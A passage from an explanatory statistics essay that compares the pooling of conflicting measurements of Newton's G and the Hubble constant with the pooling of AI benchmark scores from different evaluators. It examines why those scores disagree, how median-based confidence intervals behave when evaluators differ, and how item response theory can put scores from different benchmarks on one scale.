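Bethapudi and Desai also use nine imaginary watches from three makers to illustrate that grouping helps when groups have different errors but can't correct an error they all share. The true time is 1:00. The median of the makers' medians is 12:59, slightly closer than the overall median of 1:02, though they acknowledge designing the example to come out that way. If every watch is set forward 30 minutes, the median of medians becomes 1:29.

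Bethapudi and Desai's other subject was Newton's constant, *G*, which sets the strength of gravity. It is hard to measure, and some results differ by about ten times their stated uncertainty. They took 21 values published since 1980 and sorted them into six groups by how the experimenters had used their equipment. The median of the group medians was 6.674702, in units of 10⁻¹¹ N m² kg⁻². They gave only 68% limits, which their summary table lists as 6.67328 and 6.675565, because they thought six groups were too few for 95% limits. Six is just enough, because the full range of the group medians, 6.67328 to 6.675755, has 96.9% coverage if the groups are independent and share a median.

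Measurements of *G* still conflict. In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the most precise measurements, originally made at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. They used the bureau's torsion balance, which measures gravity through the twisting of a suspended weight. Their result was 0.028% lower than the original, a difference equal to about three quarters of the range of the six group medians. Sorting results by type of equipment would put both in the same group and hide their disagreement.

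### Two clusters since 2012

Measurements of the Hubble constant have become much more precise since 2001, but they still disagree. Wang, López-Corredoira and Wei (2023), in *The Hubble Tension Survey*, collected 216 values published from 2012 to 2022. The values formed two clusters, near 67 and 73 km/s/Mpc.

The lower cluster matches the value from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Deriving a Hubble constant from this radiation requires assuming the standard cosmological model. The upper cluster matches the value from the local distance ladder, in which astronomers use Cepheids to calibrate supernovae, then use supernovae to measure distances to farther galaxies. Results that assume the standard model tend toward the lower cluster and the rest toward the upper one, although many of the rest are well below 73.

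A statistical test for more than one peak gave a *p*-value of 0.01 for the full set, which is evidence of two clusters. When Wang and colleagues removed 64 values that reused data, the *p*-value rose to 0.12, so the repeated data had made the evidence look stronger. They could not remove all the overlap. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) describes the same problem in 163 values from 1976 to 2019, many of which updated a chain of studies that shared data and assumptions.

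The survey also supports the decision to ignore stated error bars. The 216 values scatter far more than their stated errors would explain, with a chi-squared of 516 where about 215 would be expected. Their error-weighted average is 69.35 ± 0.12, which is very precise but lies between the two clusters. Wang and colleagues compared stated errors with the scatter in values from 1976 to 2019. They estimate that a disagreement of 5 standard errors is only as surprising as one of about 2.25 would be if the errors were normally distributed and correctly stated.

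Ignoring the error bars would not resolve the conflict. Of the 216 values, 118 are below 71, so the median is too. The upper limit of the median's 95% interval, found by counting ranks, would be the fifth-lowest of the values at or above 71, which is at most 71.9. The interval would exclude the leading distance-ladder result of 73.04, even though 98 of the values are 71 or higher. Which side of the gap the median falls on depends on how many papers each approach has produced.

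### The 2001 interval against current values

By late 2026 astronomers still had not agreed on the Hubble constant. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined several kinds of local distance measurement and found 73.50 ± 0.81. They compared this with 67.24 ± 0.35 from the microwave background and 68.51 ± 0.58 from a method using the light elements formed in the early universe and the large-scale pattern of galaxies.

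Other results fall in between. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) lists a value of 70.39 from the Carnegie–Chicago Hubble Program, which calibrates supernovae with red giant stars instead of Cepheids. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) reports 71.1, with an error of about 2.4, based on the time delays between multiple images of the same distant quasar.

The table compares these values with three intervals from the 2001 paper. The middle interval combines the statistical error of 2 and the systematic error of 5 by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.4.

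| Current estimate | Value | In 65–69 (statistical error only)? | In 61.6–72.4 (both errors)? | In 64.5–74.5 (medians by method)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave background | 67.24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Light elements and galaxy pattern | 68.51 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red giants and supernovae | 70.39 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quasar delays | 71.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local distance network | 73.50 | No | No | Yes |

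How well the method did depends on which current value is right. The 2001 median was almost exactly right if the microwave-background value is correct, but 6.5 too low, more than three times its statistical error, if the local value is correct. *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026) leaves open whether the two values conflict because of new physics or because of underestimated systematic errors in at least one of the approaches.

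The second possibility can't be attributed to a single faulty calibration. According to a companion paper, also called *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), a combination of measurements that avoids the local distance ladder still differs from the microwave-background value by 2.7 standard errors. However, *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) cautions that there is no consensus yet on the distance-ladder measurements.

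Either way, the narrow statistical interval was unreliable. Most of the 331 values came from methods tied to local distances, but the most thorough recent combination of local measurements gives a figure well outside that interval. The interval based on method medians contains every value in the table, mainly because it is two and a half times as wide. A more cautious summary from the same year, the Key Project's 72 ± 8, also contains every value. *Determining the Hubble constant from Hubble parameter measurements* (2016) cites this result, in which the 8 is a single standard error that includes systematic effects.

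Casertano and colleagues dealt with shared errors directly. Before calculating anything, their group voted on which kinds of measurement to include in the main analysis. They then combined the underlying distance measurements instead of the finished Hubble constants, and tracked which distances shared a calibration. When they repeated the analysis without Cepheids or without red giants, the result barely changed. This approach needs far more information than a list of published values provides, because the analyst has to know what each result was built from.

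## How much do evaluators disagree about one model, and why?

On most benchmarks, most AI models have a public score from only one evaluator, so there are no other scores to pool it with. By comparison, Huchra's catalogue held 331 values for the Hubble constant.

### How often evaluators can be compared

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of disagreements, in *Evaluation Cards*. They merged leaderboards, harness logs and developers' reports into one database. In June 2026 it had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

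To find disagreements in the rest, they compared the highest and lowest scores and flagged any gap above 5% of the metric's scale, which is 5 points for a percentage. In 181 cases, two or more organisations had reported the same metric for the same model on the same benchmark, and 94 of these cases (52%) had a flagged gap. The paper also gives a much lower figure of 7.2%, which is the share of model-and-benchmark pairs with results from several parties that contain a flagged gap.

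The two figures differ because they have different denominators. About 900 pairs have results from more than one party, and about 65 of those contain a flagged metric. But the 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs have no shared metric to compare and can't be flagged. Among the pairs that can be compared, at least 36% (65 of 181) have a disagreement.

Neither figure separates real disagreement from chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. On a short test, chance alone can produce a gap larger than the threshold. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. On a test with thousands of questions, a gap of 4 points could be far too large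 to be due to chance and still fall below the threshold.

Some of the flagged gaps may also come from errors in matching benchmark names in the database. Evaluators use different names for the same benchmark, so Reuel and colleagues wrote software to match them. When they checked 200 benchmark names by hand, the software was right for 77.4%. They warn that merging two different benchmarks would create false disagreements, while splitting one benchmark in two would hide real comparisons.

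In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, and the example gives no size, so the two scores may well belong to different models. In another example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 71 problems, which is too many for chance, but the gap could still come from a difference in setup or a mismatched model name.

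The shortage of evaluators is a more basic obstacle to median statistics than their disagreements. A 95% interval needs at least six results, but fewer than 2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from even two parties. GPT-5 is one of the most tested models, with 213 results from 19 organisations, but these are spread over 118 benchmarks, an average of fewer than two each. Its three MATH-500 scores give an interval of 84.7% to 98.9%, with at most 75% coverage.

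Even MMLU-Pro is reported by only eight organisations, so a model could have at most eight results on it, one from each, which is one too few to drop a stray score from each end. The database is incomplete, so some models will have more results than it records. It may also count some results more than once, because it includes sites such as LLM Stats that compile scores and may have copied some of them.

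### Developers' scores and Epoch AI's reruns

Evaluators can agree closely. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, choosing the best model it had tested from each developer. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third-party result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
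|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large (third party's score) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Every gap between a developer's score and Epoch AI's is under 3 points, and none is larger than Epoch AI's standard error. Epoch AI tested whether each developer-reported score could have come from a normal distribution centred on Epoch AI's own score. The smallest *p*-value was 0.32, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-reporting is rare.

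This test could easily miss a small bias, such as a real difference of 2 or 3 points in one model's score. The standard errors are about as large as Miller's formula gives for 198 questions, so they appear to include the variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. That variation can't create a gap between two evaluators who used the same questions, so including it makes the standard errors too large for this comparison.

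Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the median gap is 1.2 points. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would happen 12.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers report slightly higher scores, and it covers only one model per developer on one multiple-choice test. The small median gap does suggest that the large gaps elsewhere are avoidable.

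### Scoring the same model by different rules

Some of the largest measured gaps come from scoring the model's output. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, changing one part of the setup at a time where possible and recording how far the scores moved.

RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, can be scored in at least two ways. An evaluator can have the model write a reply and use a program to find the chosen letter in the text. Or the evaluator can skip the reply and count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% by the first and 59.2% by the second.

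An analyst therefore can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed correction. Which model looks better also depends on the scoring method. Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 40 points with written answers but trails it by 27 with probabilities. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general, because each measures a different interaction between the model and the test.

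Other cases from the audit look more like plain faults:

| Setup choice | Benchmark and model | Score one way | Score the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the whole reply, or only its beginning | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong, or leave them out | CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Limit the reply to 5 tokens, or to 16 | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
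| Stop the reply at the first new line, or let it finish | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |

In the CTI-Bench case, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so leaving out the other 998 produced a perfect score. Under the audit's standardised setup, which used a language model to read the answers, Gemma-4 got 70.9%, far from both original figures. In the SecEval case, the hosting service rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the questions never reached GPT-5.4. Its 0.3% score came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the answer key.

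These are the most extreme results from an audit intended to find failures. For a given choice, most models' scores changed little and a few changed by large amounts. Switching between written answers and probabilities changed the scores of eight models by a median of 2.8 points. Switching between rules for finding the answer in the text also changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points.

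When scores for one model are pooled, the median tolerates wild values only if they come from a minority of evaluators. In the audit, the wild values were tied to particular models instead. RedSage-Bench's official setting was to stop at the first new line, so every evaluator who followed the instructions would have got a score near zero for Qwen3.6.

Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as success. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) kept models' outputs fixed and changed only the rule for reporting them. The largest shift was 20.9 points, on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the pass rate was 34.2% or 13.3% depending on the medal or pass definition. On τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

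### The LLaMA 65B case

In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score on a public leaderboard was far below the one in the model's own paper. Hugging Face, which operated the leaderboard, investigated by testing the same models with three different programs for running MMLU. It published its findings in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

| Model | HELM (Stanford) | Original MMLU code | EleutherAI harness |
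|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed slightly. The EleutherAI harness, for instance, added the word "Choices" and left out an opening line that named the subject. The programs differed more in how they decided what the model had answered. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and ignored every other word. HELM gave credit only when the correct letter was more probable than every other possible next word. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

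The third rule cut LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon-40B's by 3 to 4, which put Falcon-40B ahead. It raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score from about 25%, the level of guessing, to 33%. Contributors later changed the EleutherAI harness to work like the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

The median of the three LLaMA 65B scores is 63.6 because two of the three programs scored single letters. If two had scored full answers and one had scored letters, the median would have been close to 49. An analyst can't tell from the three scores alone which method to prefer.

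### Agent software and hosting companies

Results from tests of agents also disagree because of the scaffold, which supplies the tools. Epoch AI says the choice of scaffold has the biggest impact on overall performance. Scores shifted by up to 15 points in its SWE-bench Verified tests, which used three scaffolds. The scores ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

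The shared database that Batzner and colleagues built has larger gaps. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% against 42.2% with Claude Code. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the gap is sixteen tasks for Opus 4.5 but only four for Opus 4.1, which could be chance. Evidently, the scaffold that works better for one model doesn't always work better for another.

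These differences are arguably real, because an agent with better tools can do more. Each score may correctly describe what the model achieves with the software used. Differences that come from the access route are harder to defend as real.

Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs and retried each failed request up to three times, marking it wrong if the retries also failed. All the models scored differently on different hosts. GLM-4.6 varied most. The Decoder reports that its scores across 15 hosts ranged from below 40% to about 80%.

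Epoch AI traced much of this to ordinary technical faults, nearly all of which lower the score. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut replies off before the limit the evaluator had set. A few answers timed out after ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

The size of the effect depends partly on Epoch AI's decision to mark failed requests as wrong. For the results it publishes, it normally reruns failed questions until the errors are gone, so a careful evaluator would see less variation than Epoch AI did in this test. However, hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and evaluators are under the most pressure to publish quickly when a model has just come out.

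Readers can rarely check which host an evaluator used. The hosting platform is missing or marked unknown in 98% of entries in Batzner and colleagues' database.

### Different questions under the same name

Evaluators may also believe they are running the same test when they aren't. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. For each of the 42 pairs of model and benchmark, they compared their results with HELM's published records question by question.

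Three of the 42 comparisons were impossible. All three involved Entity-Matching, a test in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM and the rerun had each used 1,000 examples, with the same numbering, source files and random seed, but they had no examples in common. The program picks examples by their position in a table, and a newer version of a standard data-handling library had put the rows in a different order. Matching the questions by number would have paired all 1,000 incorrectly.

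The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from written rules. HELM's records contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun had real answers and a low but positive score. The logs showed that the model had also answered in HELM's run. Each answer began with a new line, and HELM was set to stop there, so the software deleted the text before grading it. HELM had run the model through an outside hosting company, while the rerun used a local copy.

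In a third case, the disagreement looks much more like chance. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The setup uses a temperature of 1.0, so repeated runs should differ. Here too the procedures differed, since HELM's records kept one answer per question and the rerun kept five.

All three models are old and weak by current standards, and newer ones may return empty answers less often. But the sampling fault in Entity-Matching did not come from the model, and it could affect any benchmark that draws its questions the same way.

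### When government institutes tested the same model

Published scores seldom come with enough detail to explain why they differ. Government AI institutes have been able to explain these differences better by testing a model together and comparing their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by the institutes' international network (called NAAIMES since late 2025) and finds no later ones.

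The first exercise, in late 2024, is the most useful here because three institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two of them:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
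| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight, but their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed replies of different lengths. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the US score.

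SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this test. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The UK and Singapore teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples.

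The 9.4-point gap between the US and UK scores on SQuAD2.0 is many times their stated errors, but debugging could not have closed it, because it came from a choice rather than a mistake. The institutes discussed reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies. An outsider who saw only the first results could not have told that a mistake had caused the GSM8K gap but not this one.

The later exercises provide less material for pooling. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which institutes tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin Chinese ones to see how much the computing environment mattered, so the other eight languages had only one evaluator. In the third exercise, on agents,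 Singapore and the UK led separate parts. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the purpose of this exercise was to study testing methods, and the scores were secondary.

### Causes that an evaluator can find

Chance explains some of the disagreement, probably including the spread of gpt-oss scores on GPQA-Diamond and most of the variation on WikiFact. But most of the large gaps with a known cause came from a particular choice, such as a reply limit, a stopping rule, a hosting company or a software library version.

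This weakens the analogy with the Hubble constant. Astronomers often could not find the error behind their conflicting distances for decades, so they had good reason to look for a way to combine results without finding it. The three institutes found their error during an exercise that lasted about two months. Correcting it also did more than pooling could. After debugging, the median of the three GSM8K scores rose from 94.8 to 96.2, and their full range shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6, while the range's nominal coverage stayed at 75%.

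The institutes could do this because they had each other's code and transcripts, which outsiders usually lack. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database were missing at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun, usually the temperature or the limit on reply length. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none.

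The benchmarks' own documentation often doesn't supply the missing details. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a score whether the model got a hundred questions wrong or the host returned a hundred empty replies.

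## What does the interval cover if evaluators have no common true value?

The interval's guarantee requires every result to have the same median, and differences between evaluation setups usually break that condition. An analyst can still sort such results, count ranks and attach a percentage to the interval. That percentage may be correct, but for some quantity other than a score that all the evaluators were trying to measure.

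### Evaluators as a random sample

Suppose the analyst has results from *n* evaluators chosen at random from a large population of possible evaluators, each with its own setup. The population median is the score that a randomly chosen evaluator is equally likely to land above or below. The interval covers this median with the stated probability, however much the setups differ, because the effects of setup are part of the scatter and each result still has an even chance of falling on either side of the median.

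If evaluators have no common true value, then for the seven invented scores used earlier, 64 to 70 is an 87.5% interval for the score that half of all possible evaluators would exceed. That score depends on how evaluators test as well as on the model.

An analyst can choose the evaluation setups by actual random sampling. For example, five prompts, three harnesses and four hosts make 60 setups, and the analyst could draw nine of them at random, allowing repeats, and run the model once in each. The interval from X(2) to X(8) would then cover the median over the 60 setups with probability 96.1%, and readers could check which setups make up the population. But this takes nine new runs, which pooling published scores was meant to avoid.

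### Evaluators who select themselves

The evaluators who publish scores are not a random sample. Developers test the models they sell, and leaderboard operators test the models they can access. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems in their database, so evaluators' choice of systems is far from random, at least with respect to developer.

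A convenience sample is a set of results that happened to be available. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, call inference from such samples "a risky business" and argue that statistical technique can't replace an understanding of how the data arose. Suppose evaluators who score below the population median publish half as often as those who score above it. The median of the published results is then the population's 62.5th percentile, so the interval covers that percentile instead of the population median, and readers couldn't detect the difference from the published scores alone.

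Meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies, has the same weakness. Berk and Freedman advised people to "just say no" to it, and to read the papers and summarise them instead. *Unjustified inferences about meta-analysis*, a reply to Berk that quotes this advice, acknowledges that analysts almost never sample studies at random. One defence is that all research relies on assumptions of varying plausibility, which researchers can use provisionally and improve over time. That defence helps median statistics less than it helps most methods. Median statistics is appealing because it assumes so little, and under this reading random sampling is the one assumption that gives the percentage its meaning.

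The population would also be hard to define. In Reuel and colleagues' database, only eight organisations report MMLU-Pro scores. If those eight are the whole population and all of them have tested a model, the analyst has already seen every member's score, so there is no sampling uncertainty to express. If the population includes organisations that might have run the test but didn't, someone has to decide which prompts and tools they would have used, and that decision can change the median by many points.

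New scores provide a limited check on the assumption that earlier evaluators are representative of later ones. If it holds, each new score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far. A run of new scores near the top, perhaps because scaffolds have improved, would be evidence against it. The check has little power with only one or two new results per model.

### A fixed list of evaluators

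The analyst can instead drop the idea of sampling and consider only the evaluators who actually reported. Imagine that each of them repeats its test with the setup it used before. Evaluator *i*'s result varies by chance from run to run, with its own distribution *F*ᵢ and its own median. The average of these distributions is

*F̄*(*x*) = (*F*₁(*x*) + … + *F*ₙ(*x*)) / *n*,

where *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that evaluator *i* reports *x* or less. This is the distribution of a score obtained by picking one of the *n* evaluators at random and then picking one of its runs. Its median, θ̄, is the score at which *F̄* equals 1/2.

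The interval covers θ̄ at least as often as stated. To see why, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that evaluator *i* lands below θ̄. (Assume for now that exact ties don't occur.) One evaluator may have a *p*ᵢ of 0.9 and another 0.1, but the average is 1/2 by the definition of θ̄. The number of results below θ̄, *B*, is therefore like the number of heads from *n* coins with different biases that cancel out on average. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the variance of such a count, which here is

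*n*/4 − Σ(*p*ᵢ − 1/2)².

The number of heads in *n* independent flips of fair coins has a variance of *n*/4, and biasing any of the coins lowers that variance. A coin that nearly always lands heads, for example, adds little to it.

The interval from X(*k*) to X(*n*+1−*k*) contains θ̄ when *B* is between *k* and *n* − *k*. A smaller variance doesn't by itself prove that this is more likely. In *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, Hoeffding (1956) proved that, for a fixed expected number of successes between whole numbers *b* and *c*, the probability that the actual number falls in that range is lowest when every trial has the same chance of success. Here the expected number is *n*/2, which lies between *k* and *n* − *k* when *k* is at most *n*/2. The lowest possible coverage is therefore the binomial figure for *n* fair coins.

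Suppose three of seven evaluators have a 90% chance of landing below θ̄, three have a 10% chance and one has an even chance. The interval from X(2) to X(6) then covers θ̄ with probability 97.9%, compared with 87.5% if all seven had an even chance. For the interval from X(3) to X(5), the coverage is 77.5%, compared with 54.7%.

Hoeffding also proved that the minimum occurs only when all the probabilities are equal (apart from the trivial range that includes every possible count). Here that means θ̄ is the median of every evaluator's results, which is the case covered by the theorem in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*. Coverage is therefore lowest when evaluators share a common median, and any disagreement among their medians raises it. The guarantee still holds with ties, because Hoeffding's bounds also apply separately to a miss at each end.

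### Where the limits fall, and how to tighten them

Sen (1970), in *A Note on Order Statistics for Heterogeneous Distributions*, derived inequalities for a single order statistic when the results have different distributions. According to Litvak and Tikhomirov (2019), in *Estimates for order statistics in terms of quantiles*, Sen used Hoeffding's theorem to compare the order statistic's median with the median it would have if all *n* results were independent draws from *F̄*. The same theorem applies to the interval's limits, so the second-lowest of seven results is no more likely to fall far from its usual place than it would be with seven independent draws from *F̄*.

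Litvak and Tikhomirov put the median of X(*k*) near the (*k* − 1/2)/*n* quantile of *F̄*, which for the second-lowest of seven results is the 21st percentile. Their theorem is useful for theory, but its bounds are too loose for benchmark scores. For results spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the bounds range from about a thousandth of that quantile to 8,000 times it.

If evaluators differ a lot, the ordinary interval is wider than it needs to be. *Tighter confidence intervals for quantiles of heterogeneous data* (Einmahl and He, 2026) shows how to narrow it when each evaluator has supplied at least two results. The method measures how often results from the same evaluator fall on opposite sides of the pooled median. If this rarely happens, most evaluators are consistently high or consistently low, so the count *B* varies little and the limits can be closer together.

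If seven evaluators each run the system twice and share a common median, that median should fall between the two results for about half of the evaluators. The usual large-sample calculation would then give X(4) to X(11), the 4th to 11th smallest of the 14 results, as an approximate 95% interval. If the pooled median falls between the two results for only one evaluator, Einmahl and He's variance estimate narrows the interval to X(6) to X(9).

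That example is too small for their method because the method's guarantee holds only as the number of results grows. Their simulations used 350 observations, and the nominal 95% intervals covered the median 93.0% to 95.2% of the time. In a pool of 14, the estimate would depend on a single split pair, and if no pair were split, the interval would shrink to a point.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

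If seven evaluators, whose typical scores range over ten points, each repeated their test a thousand times, an interval built from all 7,000 results would be very narrow. Hoeffding's theorem would guarantee its coverage of θ̄, which is the middle of what these seven setups produce, but the evaluators would still disagree by ten points.

Few people need to know θ̄. A company choosing a model wants to know how it will perform with the company's own software, and a regulator concerned about a dangerous skill wants to know the most the model can do. θ̄ would also change if an eighth evaluator joined, even though no one would have learned anything about the model.

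Yarkoni makes a similar complaint about psychology in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*. He argues that a verbal claim and the statistical model behind it must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and that most statistical tests in the field fail this condition. "The model scores 64 to 70" suggests observations by anyone who tests the model competently, whereas the guarantee for θ̄ concerns repeat runs by seven named organisations. *Make reported statistical analysis summaries hear no distinction see no ensembles* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, asks more bluntly why anyone would want to estimate an unknown common truth without a credible assessment that the studies share one.

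θ̄ is sometimes the right target. For example, a network of government institutes could agree in advance on its members and their setups, and commit to publishing the median of their scores as its official figure. The interval would then describe how much that figure might change if the institutes repeated the exercise. But the institutes would have to choose this target before seeing the scores, and the published results an outsider might collect were not produced under such an agreement.

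### Two clusters

Who took part matters most clearly when the results form two groups. Suppose five evaluators use a plain setup and score 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, while two use a better scaffold and score 73 and 74. The median of all seven is 61. Now suppose three of the evaluators with the plain setup switch to the better scaffold, one at a time, and each gains 15 points.

| Plain setup | Better setup | Median | 54.7% interval | 87.5% interval | Mean |
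|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 61 | 60–62 | 59–73 | 63.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 61 | 60–73 | 59–74 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 60–74 | 59–76 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 74 | 73–75 | 59–76 | 70.3 |

The model is the same in every row. The first switch leaves the median at 61, and the second moves it by 12 points because the better setup is now in the majority. The mean also depends on the counts, but each switch moves it by only about 2 points. The median is robust to a few stray results, but this also makes it insensitive to a minority that has found a better way to test the model.

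The 87.5% intervals span both clusters, so a reader would see that the evaluators disagree, but they also include scores such as 67, which neither setup produces. More evaluators would make the problem worse, because the interval could then leave out one cluster entirely. With 28 evaluators in the same proportions, 20 plain and 8 better, the interval from X(9) to X(20) has a nominal coverage of 96.4% and lies entirely among the plain scores, near 60. With 8 plain and 20 better, the same ranks give an interval entirely near 75. Two analysts could therefore publish narrow, non-overlapping intervals for the same model, and each could correctly claim more than 96% coverage of their own target.

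If the evaluators were a random sample, their median would at least estimate the population median, but in a small sample it could still fall in the wrong cluster. When 5/7 of the population uses the plain setup, a random sample of seven has a majority using the better setup 10.8% of the time. If the population were evenly divided between the two clusters, any number in the gap between them would be a population median.

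Reporting the clusters separately would be more informative. The five plain results give a range of 58 to 62 with 93.75% coverage, if they share a median. The two better results give 73 to 74, but with only 50% coverage. Splitting the pool therefore lowers confidence where results are already scarce. The analyst also has to split by recorded setup, since grouping scores by how similar they look would invalidate the coverage, but the relevant setting is missing for many published scores.

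A reader who wants to know what the model can do may reasonably give the higher cluster more weight, because a weak setup can miss an ability that a good one brings out. On that reasoning, the errors in the low scores all fall below the true value, which violates the method's assumptions in a different way.

### Results on different benchmarks

Raw percentages from different benchmarks can't be pooled, even though most models have only one evaluator on any given benchmark. A score of 90% on an easy test and a score of 30% on a hard one measure different things, so their median depends more on the choice of tests than on the model.

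Item response theory offers a possible common scale. Educational researchers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to whole-benchmark scores. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

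*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. No one observes *C*, *D* or α directly, so the method estimates them together from a table of scores. This works because many models have taken several benchmarks. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and the method can then place a model that took only the second on the same scale as a model that took only the first.

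The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale's arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Rearranging the formula turns a score into an estimate of capability:

*C* = *D* + (1/α) ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

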